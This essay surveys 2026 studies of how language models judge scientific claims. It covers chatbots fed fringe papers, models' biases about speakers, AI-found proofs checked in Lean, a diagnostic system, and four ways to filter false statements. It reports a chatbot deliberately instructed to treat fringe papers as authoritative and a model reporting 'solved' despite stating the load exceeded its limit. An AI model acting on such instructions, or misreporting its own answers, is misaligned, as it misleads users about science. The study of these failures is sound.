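Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave two chatbots fringe papers from viXra, a website for unorthodox science, to use as sources. One chatbot received ten papers on gravitational waves, and the other received ten on the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Both ran on ChatGPT 5.1, with instructions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

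Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the chatbot with fringe papers averaged 1.4. The second chatbot described gravitational waves as oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum rather than as ripples in spacetime.

The experiment shows how easily someone could build a misleading chatbot. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per subject, and nobody had to retrain the model. The experiment is weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because the instructions ruled out the comparison most likely to expose the papers. The physicists' answers provided a human standard, but nobody answered the questions under the same instructions as the model. A fairer test would mix fringe and mainstream papers and let the model judge which are credible.

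Collins and colleagues also describe a test without any fringe sources. They asked several models to write a journal paper about LIGO's detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to identify such a system. Spotting these errors is much closer to the judgement the physicists made about Clapham's paper. But the prompt asked the models to write up the finding, not to assess it, and the test had no human comparison.

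### Scientific and spiritual speakers

Experts also judge who is making a claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compared how people and six models weigh the source of a claim, using statements that sound profound but mean nothing. For the human data, Guan sampled 301 people from an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries. On a seven-point scale, those people rated the statements' credibility at 4.34 on average when they came from a scientist and 3.69 when they came from a spiritual leader.

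The models tended to do the reverse. Guan tested each one both as itself and in the role of the human participants. The models found the spiritual leader more credible in 10 of the 12 cases and showed almost no difference in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, 10 of the 12 cases favoured the scientist. The new statements were just as meaningless, so the models seem to have judged whether the wording suited the speaker. With only two statements of each kind, the study can't establish how general this tendency is. If it extends to scientific papers, models would find a fringe physicist more credible for writing like a physicist.

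A second study, also with human data, tested how confidence in a belief changes when a trusted expert calls the mechanism behind it "a mystery". People lost confidence in both religious and scientific beliefs. When models answered as those same people, the confidence they reported fell for the scientific beliefs but hardly at all for the religious ones.

The last study tested six language models and no human participants. The models read about two villagers who had forecast a river's level for 20 weeks, one correctly 18 times and the other 10. Each villager then endorsed explanations of other events, such as a fever caused by conditions in the goat pens (a natural explanation) or by spirits from the burial ground (a spiritual one). In five of the six models, the better forecaster's support raised the rating of a natural explanation by 18 to 30 points out of 100 more than the worse forecaster's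 did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

Limiting trust in this way can be sensible, since a good river forecaster may know nothing about ghosts. All six models also became less responsive to the better forecaster's views on natural causes if that forecaster credited a river spirit. For two of them, the drop was about as large when the forecaster relied on intuition, so it may have been caused by the lack of a checkable method rather than the spirit itself.

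### Two models that rejected none of 28 mechanisms

In *Phenomenon-first problem formulation with language models in metal-organic frameworks*, Jihan Kim (2026) asked a model to propose new science and then had models judge the proposals. Metal–organic frameworks are crystals with tiny pores that can hold other molecules. Kim gave 80 combinations of molecules and types of crystal to GPT-6 Astra and asked for an unusual behaviour that might result from each. The model made 57 proposals and abstained 23 times. Kim then grouped similar ideas, which left 28 mechanisms.

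GPT-6 Astra judged 27 of them plausible and was uncertain about one. Claude Opus 5 judged 26 plausible and was uncertain about two. Neither rejected any. There was no human panel, and the two judgements weren't independent because the Claude session included part of Astra's review.

A judge that approved everything would have produced nearly the same result, but the models may still have been right. GPT-6 Astra had already abstained where it saw no distinctive behaviour to propose, and a later literature search found close precedents for 14 of the 28 mechanisms, which makes those 14 more likely to be plausible. To measure how well the models reject bad ideas, Kim would have had to include some mechanisms known to be wrong.

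GPT-6 Astra was fairly consistent about when to abstain. When Kim repeated all 80 requests, it made the same choice between proposing and abstaining in 74. In the other six, it abstained the first time and made a proposal the second. The content of its proposals varied more, and one of the two ideas that later did well in simulations didn't appear in the repeat run.

### Mathematical discoveries and original thought

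Collins and Thorne write that models have reached PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. They think much of the apparent improvement in models comes from changes in what people have written. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this view, because nobody has published a solution for the model to repeat.

One such problem concerned 3SAT, the task of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be met. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For example, a running time of 2^(n/100) would be compatible with the hypothesis, but 2^(n/log n) would not. An internal Claude model found the core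 of the algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Another result came in November from the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI). *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. Roughly, if a polynomial in yes-or-no variables has a low degree, and its value always lies between 0 and 1 but varies substantially, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out huge quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

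Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a failed 2019 attempt to prove the conjecture. He reports that a proof checker has certified the new proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The proof also confirmed what most experts expected, since few of them believed that the speedups it rules out existed.

These discoveries are strong evidence against Collins and Thorne's view, at least if finding a proof that eluded experts for years counts as original thought. The models relied on published methods, and Anthropic's paper has 92 references, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

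Collins and Thorne have a partial reply, because they make an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, whose members agree so completely on methods that research consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason machines shouldn't contribute to these. Mathematics arguably qualifies, because everyone accepts the same rules of proof. But if the exception covers problems this hard, the original claim becomes much narrower, because solving such problems takes far more than searching the literature.

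Kim provides some evidence on a stronger version of their view, that models can answer questions but can't choose good ones. When GPT-6 Astra received information about the molecules but not the crystals, two families of ideas made up 66% of its proposals. When it also received descriptions of the crystals, its proposals covered 21 families instead of 8. GPT-6 Astra wrote those descriptions, but Kim designed the process, chose which proposals to pursue and interpreted the results. One proposal was that water could turn ethanol molecules around inside a pore without driving them out. Simulations of real frameworks reproduced this effect, so the model contributed a useful question, though with a lot of human direction.

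### What a proof checker contributes

Lean, the checker used for these proofs, requires a proof to be written in a precise formal language. It checks that each step follows from the axioms and what the proof has already established. For example, inferring b = c from a × b = a × c looks reasonable, but it fails when a is zero, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2. Lean rejects the step unless the proof establishes that a isn't zero.

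The checker accepts any theorem if every step of the proof is valid, however implausible the theorem seems, and rejects even a true theorem if the proof has a gap. A physicist's heuristic, by contrast, works quickly on almost any kind of claim but sometimes rejects good work.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." A reader who judged the paper by its style might well have put it aside, but the proof had a Lean certificate.

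Experts can also misjudge which theorems are likely to be true. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grows with n. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. In November, OpenAI published a proof that ω is 9/4. But surprises like this get more attention than confirmations, so they can't show how often experts are wrong.

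A checker is especially valuable when a proof is too long for anyone to read in full. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Some experts already rely on such checks. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that a model's proof of one of his favourite open problems is correct, partly because he has heard that a Lean version exists.

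Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. It would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. So someone must compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models made this comparison for Anthropic's 3SAT proof. It also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the same hypothesis covered a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced.

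How much of the success belongs to the model and how much to the checker? Suppose that a model has a probability p of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, and that a checker accepts only correct proofs. The chance of having a proof after N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts is correct is 99.3%. Without a checker, someone who picked one of the 500 at random would have only a 1% chance of choosing a correct proof. The checker therefore makes an unreliable model very useful. But it can only identify correct proofs that the model has produced. If p were one in a billion, all 500 attempts would almost certainly fail, however good the checker was.

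Models also reject many of their own ideas before the final check. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis and that none worked. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself and found a new result. The copies refereed one another's work and ran thousands of numerical checks. Anthropic says other copies then looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. Claude still recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined them.

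### Diagnosis from written cases

Models can also do well in medicine, which has no equivalent of Lean. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, of the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

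This study directly compares the system with humans, which most of the other tests do not. The system had to rule out many plausible alternatives to reach a diagnosis, so its score is good evidence of judgement. It also chose which questions to ask, which is harder than picking an answer from a complete description.

However, the model worked from written cases, after someone else had examined the patients and noticed what mattered. The study therefore supports the view that a model can reason well from a written description, but it doesn't test whether the model could make the observations itself. Diagnosing a patient is also a different skill from noticing an error in a medical record, such as a draft's mention of a splint that nobody applied.

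### Four ways to reject false statements

A developer who wants to filter out a model's false statements can ask the same model to criticise them, ask a second model, compare them with retrieved documents, or use formal checking. No study described here tried all four on the same claims, so their success rates aren't directly comparable:

| Check | A result from 2026 | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
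| Self-criticism | Opus 5 rejected all 21 impossible designs that it had accepted in full answers | Errors that the model makes both times |
| Second model | Claude Opus 5 rejected none of the 28 mechanisms that GPT-6 Astra had reviewed | Errors that both models share |
| Retrieval | A search found close precedents for 14 of those 28 mechanisms | Errors in the sources, or claims that no source covers |
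| Formal checking | Lean checked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

Self-criticism seems to work best when the model is asked for it in a separate question. In full answers, Opus 5 often stated that the load was too great and still reported "solved", but it made no such mistakes when asked only about feasibility. The weaker GPT-6-Luna rejected only 14 of 20 impossible disks even when asked only that question. Comparing repeated answers and reading a model's internal confidence are also limited because neither can expose an error that the model makes consistently and confidently.

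A penalty for errors can also make a model more critical of its own answers. Yang and Wang tried a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of 9 points for an error. Under this rule, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, with no false alarms. But the rule made Claude Haiku 5.5 much too cautious, and it rejected 16 of 20 valid beams.

The value of a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes. If each model misses a share m of false statements and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

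m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

Suppose two models each miss 20% of false statements. If their misses are independent, only 4% of false statements get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and with a correlation of 1, the second model adds nothing. Misses are likely to be more correlated between copies of the same model than between models from different companies. Kim's two judges came from different companies and still gave the same verdict on 27 of the 28 mechanisms, but they may have agreed because both were right.

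Retrieval gives the model outside information and can correct errors that more thinking would miss. In Kim's study, a version of GPT-6 Astra with web access ran 197 searches to find the precedents. Yang and Wang got a clearer result when they gave models a sheet stating the correct limit and whether the design exceeded it. The models then rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs, although GPT-6-Luna still rejected many valid ones. But retrieved text can also do harm, as it did for the chatbots with fringe papers.

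Formal checking is the most reliable of the four where it applies because, unlike a tool that only supplies information, it can block a false answer. When Yang and Wang let Opus 5 run Python code, its rejection rate didn't change detectably. In 22 of the 28 replies that accepted an impossible design, the model's code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

A short program could have caught the beam with a load factor of 2.211 and a limit of 1.701 by rejecting any answer where the load was above the limit. This check requires no general sense of what is plausible. But someone has to know in advance which two numbers to compare, and for a claim such as the one in Weber's 1996 paper, there may be no such pair.
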